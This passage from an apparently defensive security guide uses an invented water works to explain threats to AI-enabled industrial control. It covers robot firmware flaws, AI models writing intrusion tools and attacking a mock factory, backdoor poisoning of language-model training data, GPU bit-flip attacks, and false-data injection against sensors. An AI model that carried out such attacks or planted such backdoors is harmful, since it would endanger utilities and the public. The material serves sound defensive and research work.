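The works can now score each entry point for exposure and harm. In this invented scheme, exposure is 3 if anyone on the internet can reach the entry point, 2 if an attacker must first get into the office network or an outside company, and 1 if the attacker must be on site. Harm is 3 if the attacker could change the dose or the operator's screen, 2 if they could change or stop the recommendation, and 1 if they could affect only information that staff check elsewhere.

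| Entry point | Exposure | Harm | Score | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modem on the PLC | 3 | 3 | 9 | Remove it and change the PLC's password |
| Maintenance page with the factory password | 3 | 2 | 6 | Change the password and block the page from outside the works |
| Link between office and plant | 2 | 3 | 6 | Allow only connections that the plant starts |
| Vendor's remote connection | 2 | 2 | 4 | Open it only by appointment, with personal accounts and a log |
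| Technician's laptop | 1 | 3 | 3 | Keep a dedicated laptop on site |
| Assistant's cloud link | 2 | 1 | 2 | Limit the records that the assistant can read |

The product only ranks the entries, and a 6 isn't twice as dangerous as a 3. Of the two entries that score 6, the maintenance page comes first because it has a known flaw and takes minutes to fix. The assistant's low score depends on staff following the rule to take dosing figures and the state of the trip from the original records. If they stop, the harm rises to 3 and the score to 6.

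Most of these fixes remove or narrow an entry point rather than patch it. Removing the modem also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, whereas a patch fixes one flaw and has to wait for an outage. The fixes do have drawbacks. For example, if the vendor's connection opens only by appointment, somebody has to be at the works when the new model arrives.

Staff then need to check that the fixes work, preferably on a copy of the system. AI may make this cheaper. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude, the company's language model, to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than the work would otherwise have taken. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that result, but a small utility that cannot afford a team of testers might still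 benefit.

### Weaknesses built into a product

The water works can remove a modem, but a weakness that the manufacturer built in is much harder for an owner to remove, as buyers of robots from the Chinese company Unitree have found.

In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of flaws in Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control. A second set, UniBLEed, became public on 27 August 2026. A researcher named Laflamme had found two ways to take over the G1 EDU humanoid, one from the local network and one over Bluetooth. Both sets of flaws were in ordinary software around the robot's AI, such as the function that connects the robot to Wi-Fi.

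| Type of flaw | UniPwn (2025) | UniBLEed (2026) | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or exposed keys | Hard-coded keys that became public | A key that any program on the robot could read; a cloud service that released keys to people who did not own the robot | A separate key for each robot in protected storage, and an ownership check |
| Weak authentication | Knowledge of the public key counted as proof of identity | Network and Bluetooth functions that required no login | A login for each user, and a button to press on the robot before pairing |
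| Command injection | Wi-Fi settings that the robot ran as commands | A similar flaw in Wi-Fi setup, together with memory and file-upload flaws | Strict checks on input, and setup software without administrator rights |
| Spread between robots | Possible over Bluetooth, according to the finders | Tested on two robots | Bluetooth off after setup, as well as the controls above |

A shared key is dangerous because anyone who extracts it from one robot can use it on all the others. By 2026, this weakness had been only partly fixed. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* describes a key that belongs to the individual robot, but until that summer Unitree's cloud service let other people's accounts recover it without checking who was requesting it, which removed most of the benefit of separate keys.

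Authentication was missing in several places. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's record of the network attack, describes a service that passed messages to the robot's internal control system without requiring a login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) covers the Bluetooth attack, which needed neither pairing nor a password. *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes a related problem in the Go2, some versions of which accept programming messages from anyone on the same network. Designers of such systems often assume that every device on the internal network can be trusted, but that assumption fails when a robot is on shared Wi-Fi.

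Command injection occurs when software runs text as an instruction instead of treating it as data. It resembles prompt injection, but programmers can reliably prevent it by keeping the text separate from the command. Even so, an injection flaw turned up in Unitree's Wi-Fi setup again a year after UniPwn. The network attack also used a flaw in the chat software's upload function for knowledge files, which let an attacker save a file outside its intended folder. The robot has that upload function only because it has a chat feature, so this is an entry point that AI added.

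The evidence for spread between robots is weaker. Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that one infected robot could infect others with no human help. However, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public vulnerability record, CISA rates the technical impact as total but judges that attackers could not automate the attack. Laflamme tried the UniBLEed technique on just two robots in the same room, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. An outbreak in a warehouse full of robots is plausible, but these tests don't establish how far or how fast it would spread.

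### What Unitree has patched

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The GCVE record lists the Go2 and B2 as vulnerable up to firmware version 1.1.8, and the G1 and H1 up to 1.4.4. Updating the G1 EDU past 1.4.4 was not enough to make it safe, because UniBLEed affects that model up to version 1.5.2.

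Unitree handled UniBLEed better. It added the ownership check to its cloud service within about two months of the report and paid a $5,000 bounty. Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal. But when the flaws became public, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that fixed them on the robot itself. Owners could also still recover their own robots' keys.

In February 2026, the security research group AHA! disclosed in *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) that Unitree protects its firmware updates with a hard-coded key. An attacker who recovers the key can alter an update, and the robot will still trust it. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* lists all of Unitree's products at that date as apparently affected. To fix this, the manufacturer can digitally sign each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the robot can check the signature with a public key. An attacker who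 takes a robot apart would then find only the public key, which can't be used to sign updates.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advises owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off until a fix arrives. He adds, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Buyers have more influence before they pay, so the water works should ask its dosing-model vendor whether every customer's server has the same key or password, how the server verifies an update, and how long the vendor took to fix the last reported flaw.

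### The Monterrey intrusion

AI can also shorten the time defenders have to close such weaknesses. The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

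Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. After breaking into a utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker used Claude to survey it and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data collected. Within hours, Claude identified a server that connected the office to the plant's monitoring and control systems, although the attacker had not been looking for one. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's controls.

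Claude also wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and revised it during the intrusion. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours, but nobody can check this by rerunning the intrusion without AI. The techniques were already public.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, chief executive of the security company Red Sift, who believes that AI tools lower the barrier to entry "almost to zero". Dragos, however, has not seen real attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

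Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, argues that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities also need such monitoring. The argument has merit even though prevention worked in Monterrey, where a password blocked the attack. That password was the only barrier between the office network and a server with a view into the plant, and another utility may not have changed the default. The equivalent at the water works is the exchange server, which should require a second proof of identity and raise an alarm after repeated failed logins.

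### Booz Allen's test plant

On 6 October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a study of what AI models can do once they have a route towards the controls. It built an isolated mock factory in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of real devices, including PLCs, operator screens, a supervisory system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The network had separate office, intermediate and production zones. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the team used two advanced models from leading providers, which it declined to name. It gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. The models needed human approval before using any vulnerability or moving any equipment.

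The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working attacks and moved into the production systems. Help Net Security reports that one model took just over 16 minutes to get past the perimeter and start work in the control zone. In another run, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved the arm.

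Two findings from the test of the supervisory system matter for the design of zones. A model changed the wrong version of the operators' display, detected that the change had no effect, and then found the right version. It also found that one gateway had open, trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to all of them while showing the operators false information. A firewall in front of each PLC would not have helped if it trusted the gateway, so engineers designing conduits should count the devices each one reaches.

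Defences slowed the models. Firewalls and divided networks blocked some actions, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local-control setting on a motor prevented a remote start in one test. This setting is cheap, and the water works could use a similar one on its dosing pump if nobody needs to start the pump remotely. In other cases, the models found another way, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which is harder to detect because the traffic looks normal.

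Booz Allen calls the results preliminary. The company, which sells cybersecurity services, chose both the objectives and the environment, and Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* says that only independent replication could show how widely the findings apply. The same article notes that a model's remark about making the screens "lie" described something it inferred it could do, not proof that it had deceived a real operator. The 16-minute time comes from one run that started at the perimeter of a laboratory network, which no security team was defending as one would at a working plant.

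### How much faster attackers have become

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another test, in which researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a working attack on one WAGO controller to a different model from the same maker. They eventually succeeded, but the work ended with a controller that no longer functioned. A broken controller might be of little use for spying, but disabling one is still an attack on the plant that relies on it.

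AI models also plan better than they execute. The security company Frenos had ten models plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, and the three best produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. In a Booz Allen evaluation, all nine leading models tested failed to find a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports.

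Relying on that limit would be unwise. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test on a well-defended imitation of a company's office network, in which it had planted no attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. The network also contained no industrial equipment, but the attackers who reached the petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017 started from its office network.

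The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. For the water works, this means reviewing its target security levels. Level 2 assumes an attacker with general skills, and level 3 assumes one who knows control systems, but in Monterrey the attacker got much of that knowledge from Claude. The works should therefore raise the exchange and model zones from level 2 to level 3, since both lie on the route from the office to the dosing pump. If it can't afford to do so this year, it should still remove the modem and the factory password first, because an attacker can use either without AI.

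## Protecting the model, its training data and its hardware

Removing the modem and the factory password makes it harder for an intruder to reach the dosing model. But every three months the water works installs a file that somebody else made from data that has passed through several computers. An attacker who alters the data or the file before installation doesn't need to break into the plant, because the water works will install the result itself.

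### From the historian to the running model

The table follows the dosing model from the first record in the historian to the server that runs it.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Likely effect | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Records in the historian | Wrong doses in some conditions | Comparison with a protected copy and with handwritten sample results |
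| Training | The vendor's code, data or settings | Almost any behaviour, including a backdoor | Independent retraining; tests across the whole operating range |
| Packaging | The model file | A different model, or a hidden program | Inspection of the file on an isolated machine |
| Delivery | The file on its way to the works | A substituted or outdated model | Signature and version number |
| Start-up | The server's firmware, operating system or serving software | False doses from a genuine model | Verified start-up |
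| Operation | The model's numbers in memory | Absurd or useless doses | Error-correcting memory; regular tests with known inputs |

Several of these checks rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. A hash only reveals later changes, so it matters when the works calculates it. If the vendor calculates one when it collects the training data, that hash won't reveal edits that an attacker has already made to the records.

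The works can calculate a hash of each day's records at midnight and store it on a machine that the historian cannot write to. If somebody edits July's records in November, the records will no longer match July's hashes. Hashing doesn't help if a reading was already false when the sensor sent it. Detecting false readings requires checks on the sensors.

The assistant is harder to check because the works never receives the model. The supplier could replace the model overnight. The works can ask for a contract clause requiring advance notice of model changes, and can ask the assistant the same questions every week to see whether the answers have changed.

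### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and the vendor will probably notice. A backdoor, such as the one planted through last summer's records in the earlier example, is harder to find because the model otherwise works normally.

Suppose the historian holds 8,760 hourly records, covering one year, and the river was warmer than 20 degrees Celsius for 200 of those hours. If the right dose in those hours was 2 milligrams per litre and the edited records indicate 1.2, the retrained model recommends 0.8 milligrams per litre too little.

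If the model's usual error is 0.1 milligrams per litre, its average error over the year becomes:

(8,560 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.8) ÷ 8,760 = 0.12 milligrams per litre

An increase from 0.10 to 0.12 could easily pass for normal variation between versions. The vendor might not even see the increase, because developers commonly test a model on records held back from the same data set. If the attacker edited those records too, the model's predictions will match them and its score will not get worse.

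The works can find this backdoor by calculating the error for warm water separately, using sample results that the attacker couldn't edit. That error is eight times the usual figure. This check works only because somebody thought to look at warm water. If the trigger were a rare combination, such as warm, clear water at a very high flow, the test records might contain no examples of it.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

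Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training data matters much more than their share. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew.

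The team, drawn mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

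The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The same pattern appeared in experiments with other backdoors that took less compute. In one, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model also behaved normally when given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would still have missed the backdoor.

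The figure of 250 may not apply directly to the assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker might need more documents to teach a model to report false trip tests only at one water works. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

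The result is even less informative about the dosing model, because the study didn't include models that learn from sensor readings. I expect the share of altered records to matter more there. A trigger phrase can be so unusual that no clean document contains it, so no clean text contradicts the backdoor. Warm water, however, also appears in clean records, so if the attacker edited only 100 of the 200 warm hours, a simple model that averages similar hours would recommend about 1.6 milligrams instead of 1.2. The attacker could use a combination of readings that almost never occurs as the trigger, but would then have to wait for it or fake it.

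### Model files that run programs

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Developers have long saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores a list of steps for rebuilding the model in memory. These steps can call any function on the computer, so loading the file amounts to running a program with the full rights of the account that loads it.

An accuracy test doesn't help, because the hidden program can run on the tester's computer first and then load a good model. Scanning tools can look for suspicious steps without loading the file, but an attacker can try to disguise those steps.

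A file format that cannot store a program is safer. The safetensors format, for example, stores only the model's numbers with their names and dimensions. The software that reads it can still have bugs, and the model still needs separate code to prepare its inputs and do the calculations. The works should therefore check that code as it would any other software, and turn off any feature that downloads and runs code supplied with a model.

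### Signatures, provenance and verified start-up

The vendor should sign the hash of each model file with a private key that only it holds, as with the robot firmware described earlier. The works should get the matching public key separately, for example when it signs the contract, because an attacker who can replace the model on a download page can also replace a key posted there.

A model's provenance is its recorded history. For each version, the vendor should record the hash of the training data, the version of the training code, the settings, the date and the person who approved the release. If staff later discover that somebody edited the training data from July, they can use this history to find every model trained on it.

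A bill of materials lists the component's parts, including software libraries, any pre-trained model the vendor started from and the data sets. When a company announces a flaw in a library, the works can search the list instead of waiting to hear from the vendor. Both documents are only as reliable as the people and tools that produce them, so the works should compare them with the files it receives.

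Verified start-up protects the computer that runs the model. Code fixed in the hardware checks the first program to run, which checks the operating system, which can then check the serving software and the model. Many systems stop checking at the operating system, so an engineer should ask whether the checks include the model file.

The start-up software can also have flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists an improper-authentication flaw in the start-up firmware of Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, small computers used in robots and other devices. The flaw affects version 35.6.2 and earlier of the modules' software.

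An attacker may also reinstall an old version, which still has a valid signature. If version 12 fixes a flaw, reinstalling version 11 brings the flaw back. The server can prevent this by storing a minimum version number in protected hardware and refusing anything lower. However, the works may have a good reason to return to version 11, for instance if version 12 recommends poor doses. The works should therefore raise the minimum only when an old version turns out to be unsafe, not automatically with every release.

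### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that somebody with the vendor's private key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer was entitled to use the key, which a thief could have copied.

A valid signature also does not show that the model is good. If the vendor trains on the edited warm-water records without noticing the edits, it will unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor. The signature would be just as valid on a model that the vendor built for another town with different water, or on a pickle file that contains a malicious program.

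The signature covers only the file on disk. Once the server has loaded the model, an attacker may be able to change the copy in memory without changing the file.

### How one bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight, a number that sets how strongly one value influences another, in 16 bits. In the common half-precision format, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction. The exponent scales the number by a power of two.

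A weight of 0.5 is 2 to the power of −1. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so the five bits hold 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, which is 30. The exponent is now 30 − 15 = 15, and the weight is 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768.

Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would hardly matter. The top exponent bit is 0 for every weight between −2 and 2, which includes most weights in typical models, so an attacker has many targets.

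### Three attacks on GPU memory

Computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program rapidly activates one row many thousands of times, charge can leak from nearby rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. A team at the University of Toronto has shown that it also works on some graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models.

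Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked an Nvidia A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers. They found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested. They then arranged for another user's image-recognition model, ResNet50, to occupy the vulnerable memory. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut the model's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%.

That is the worst result from up to 50 attempts, which took about half an hour. On average, though, the attack destroyed nearly all of a model's accuracy within eight attempts. Two of the other bits the team tried were fraction bits, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker needed to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction off. The team found no flips on the A100 or the RTX 3080.

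ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) reported GPUBreach on 8 April. This attack is more serious because the attacker no longer needs to share the GPU with a victim. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. An ordinary program could then read and change all of the A6000's memory.

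From there, the team took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU (a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach) turned on. They also changed one instruction in a mathematical library that models use, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The model's weights were still correct, so checking them would not have revealed this change. Like GPUHammer, the attack needed error correction to be off.

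Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. On these GPUs, it can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like one, in which case the hardware changes a fourth bit and counts the error as corrected. Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence, and it stopped both earlier attacks because they flipped too few bits to hit the same block twice.

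Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame error correction by hammering GPU memory much harder. With error correction off, they produced about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. With it on, they recorded 94 errors on an A6000 that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one that corrupted data without being detected.

Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset it. The team could cause about one such error an hour, which is enough to keep a model out of service. They could also take over the host computer in less than two minutes, after about four days of preparation. The silent error let them do this even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors gave them only about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped their program, and they demonstrated a takeover this way only with the IOMMU off.

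The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates the paper to 25 August 2026. The article reports that the takeover works on all four GPU models with error correction on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn error correction on.

| Attack | Access needed | Error correction | Main result |
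|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A program on a GPU shared with the victim | Off | Model accuracy close to zero |
| GPUBreach | A program on the GPU | Off | Control of the whole computer |
| GPUThor | A program on the GPU and about four days of preparation | On | Repeated crashes; control of the whole computer |

### Whether industrial devices meet these conditions

To use Rowhammer, an attacker must be able to run a program on a vulnerable GPU, and many industrial devices don't allow that. The dosing model has only four inputs and can run on an ordinary processor, so its server may not have a GPU. If it has one, only the vendor's software should run there. An intruder who controlled the server could change the recommended dose directly, so Rowhammer would mainly help one with only a limited account.

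Robots and cameras often use modules such as the Jetson, in which the processor and GPU share low-power memory. The three studies attacked a different type, GDDR6, so the GPUThor results may not apply to these modules. The modules could still be vulnerable, because other researchers have produced Rowhammer bit flips in low-power memory, including through a phone's built-in GPU.

The closest match in a factory would be a workstation that has one of the four affected GPUs and lets several contractors run programs, perhaps one used to inspect products by camera. The assistant's supplier may also share GPUs between customers, so the factory should ask whether it does. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls compromising an industrial server through its GPU "complex, largely theoretical". That seems fair for most plants, since a default password is much easier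 to exploit.

However, a malicious model file could give an attacker the program on the GPU that all three attacks need. Refusing such files therefore also helps defend against Rowhammer, and it takes almost no effort.

After GPUThor, Nvidia advised combining error correction with the IOMMU, and OSG (2026), a network that shares computers for research, passed this advice on to its members. Owners should also watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. Monitoring also has gaps, because the count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand in the GPUThor tests.

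Error correction is still worth having, since memory can also develop faults without an attacker. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed AI models by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Neither would be a problem for a model that recommends a dose every few minutes.

### Accepting a new version of the chlorine model

When the vendor sends its quarterly update, the plant should keep the old version running while staff test the new one. The thresholds below are invented, and each plant would have to set its own.

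| Step | What staff do | When they reject the version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Verify the signature and version number on the exchange server | Either check fails |
| 2. History | Compare the provenance record and bill of materials with the previous ones | The vendor cannot explain a change |
| 3. Loading | Load the model on an isolated test machine, from a format that cannot hold a program | It tries to open a connection or start another program |
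| 4. Accuracy | Test it separately on cold, warm, clear and muddy water, using independently checked records | The average error in any group exceeds 0.2 milligrams per litre |
| 5. Full range | Compare its doses with the old version's across all plausible inputs | A difference above 0.3 milligrams per litre has no good explanation |
| 6. Bad inputs | Enter a water temperature of 50 degrees, then leave a reading out | It returns a normal-looking dose without a warning |
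| 7. Trial | Run it in observe-only mode beside the old version for two weeks | Staff cannot explain a large disagreement |

The fifth step offers the best chance of finding a backdoor that nobody suspects. Testing 20 values for each of the model's four inputs means running 160,000 combinations, which takes less than three minutes at one millisecond each. A plot of the results would show the dose falling by 0.8 milligrams once the water passes 20 degrees. An engineer should find that suspicious, because chlorine generally breaks down faster in warm water.

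The test could miss a trigger that lies between two of the chosen values, such as a temperature of exactly 14.37 degrees, so staff should add random values. It also becomes impractical for models with more inputs. If the model also read the same four measurements from an hour earlier, there would be 25.6 billion combinations, and the test would take almost ten months. The works therefore has a security reason to prefer a model with few inputs, if it is accurate enough.

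After installation, staff should enter 20 reference inputs on the live server and compare the doses with those from the test machine. A difference could mean that somebody installed the wrong file, altered the serving software or changed the model in memory. The server can repeat the comparison every morning, with some new inputs each time so that an intruder cannot pass the check by storing the right answers.

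Someone at the works, not the vendor, should approve the new version and record its hash. If the component is certified, that person must also check whether the update requires recertification. If the new version fails, the works can keep the old one as long as it is still accurate and has no known security flaw. Otherwise, operators should set the dose without the model until the vendor sends a better version.

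A two-week trial in January includes no warm water, so if a version arrives in winter, the works should repeat the comparison in the first warm week of the year, before operators start to rely on the version's summer doses.

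## Checking the sensor readings and messages the AI relies on

A dosing model that has passed every acceptance test can still recommend a dangerous dose, because its readings are its only information about the water. If the historian shows more chlorine than the water contains, even a perfect model will recommend adding too little. Unlike poisoned training data, false readings don't change the model, so inspecting its file and history won't detect them.

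An attacker can send a model false sensor data, alter the physical scene in front of a working camera, or insert text that a language model treats as an instruction. A broken sensor can also produce false data, which makes many of the same checks useful even at a plant with no attackers.

### What three chlorine sensors can reveal

Suppose the waterworks has three chlorine sensors at the same point in a pipe, and they read 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 milligrams per litre. The best estimate is the average, 1.0. A residual is a reading minus the estimate, so the residuals here are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. A residual test squares these numbers, adds them up and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

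The threshold depends on how much the sensors normally disagree. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.06 gives a false alarm in about 5% of tests. The table shows the result for the true readings and for three attacks.

| What the attacker does | Readings | Average | Residuals | Sum of squares | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.02 | No |
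| Raises the third reading by 0.6 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.2, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Raises the first two by 0.6 | 1.6, 1.7, 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.2, 0.3, −0.5 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Raises all three by 0.6 | 1.6, 1.7, 1.5 | 1.6 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.02 | No |

The test measures only how far the sensors disagree, so it can't detect an error they all share. If they all read 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre too high and the works aims for 1.0, operators will lower the dose until the screen shows 1.0, when the water contains only 0.4. The trip won't help, because it acts only when there is too much chlorine.

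When the attacker raises two readings, the test triggers an alarm, but the largest residual belongs to the third sensor, so an operator who discards the outlier loses the only accurate reading. Staff should therefore respond to an alarm by testing a water sample by hand rather than trusting the readings that agree.

The threshold is also a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. If the works ran the test every hour, a 5% false alarm rate would mean more than one false alarm a day, and operators would soon ignore them. Raising the threshold to 0.14 would cut false alarms to about one every six weeks, but the attacker could then add 0.6 to the third reading without setting off the alarm.

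### The general form of the attack

Power grids have the same problem on a larger scale. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it calculates the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each junction, from thousands of meter readings. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplified, linear form, the relationship is:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown quantities, and e the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers, or matrix, that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading. For the chlorine sensors, x is a single number, the true chlorine level, and H is a column of three ones.

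The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then checks whether the residuals z − Hx̂ are too large. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can get past this check. Let a be the list of amounts the attacker adds to the readings, and c the errors the attacker wants in the estimate. The attacker chooses:

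a = Hc

This is exactly the change in the readings that a real change of c in the grid would cause. The best-fitting estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are:

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

These residuals are the same as those from the true readings, so if the true readings would have passed, the false ones pass too. In the chlorine example, c is 0.6 and a is 0.6 for each of the three sensors.

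To do this, the attacker has to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and has to control the right meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong requirements, but the number of meters can be small. In their simulation of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to alter only ten meters to put a chosen error into one unknown.

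Ten can be enough because each unknown affects only the meters near it. For the same reason, protecting one meter on a grid rules out a perfectly hidden attack only on the unknowns that affect its reading, so the operator has to protect many meters, in well-chosen places. At the water works, protecting one sensor rules out such an attack because all three measure the same quantity, though a small change could still hide in the normal noise.

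Later work describes attacks that need less inside knowledge. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the electrical properties of the lines. The attack also targets the full, nonlinear equations of alternating current, whereas Liu and colleagues used the linear approximation. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the residual test can fail whenever the false readings satisfy the nonlinear equations. They conclude that grid operators need defences beyond checking whether measurements are consistent.

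Replacing the residual test with a machine-learning detector may not solve the problem, because a detector that has learned what normal readings look like may accept false ones that resemble them. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can now produce fake thermal readings and laser scans that are physically consistent and get past standard anomaly detectors.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

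An attacker who can't alter the data may be able to alter what the sensor picks up. Most research on this concerns traffic signs. In a hiding attack, stickers on a real sign stop the recognition model from detecting it. In an appearance attack, the model mistakes some other object, such as a poster, for a sign. Both attacks use adversarial inputs, and the camera is working properly during each.

Researchers used to test these attacks mainly on academic recognition models. In a study accepted at NDSS 2025, a computer security conference, a team tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

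The team identified one likely reason, which it called spatial memorization. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it at a certain place, instead of starting afresh with every camera image.

Suppose a car takes 20 images as it approaches a stop sign, and stickers hide the sign in 90% of them. A researcher who tests single images would report a 90% success rate. But a car that remembers earlier images needs to recognise the sign only once. If the images are independent, the chance that the stickers work in all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%.

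Repeated images have the opposite effect on an appearance attack, making it more likely to succeed. If the model mistakes a poster for a sign in only 10% of images, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 images is about 88%. Real images taken a moment apart resemble each other, so the true effect would be smaller. A car might also require several detections in a row before it accepts a sign, which would make it harder to fake a sign but easier to hide a real one. The success rate on single images is a poor guide to what the car will do, so an assessor should ask for tests of the whole system.

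### A stronger attack with fake signs

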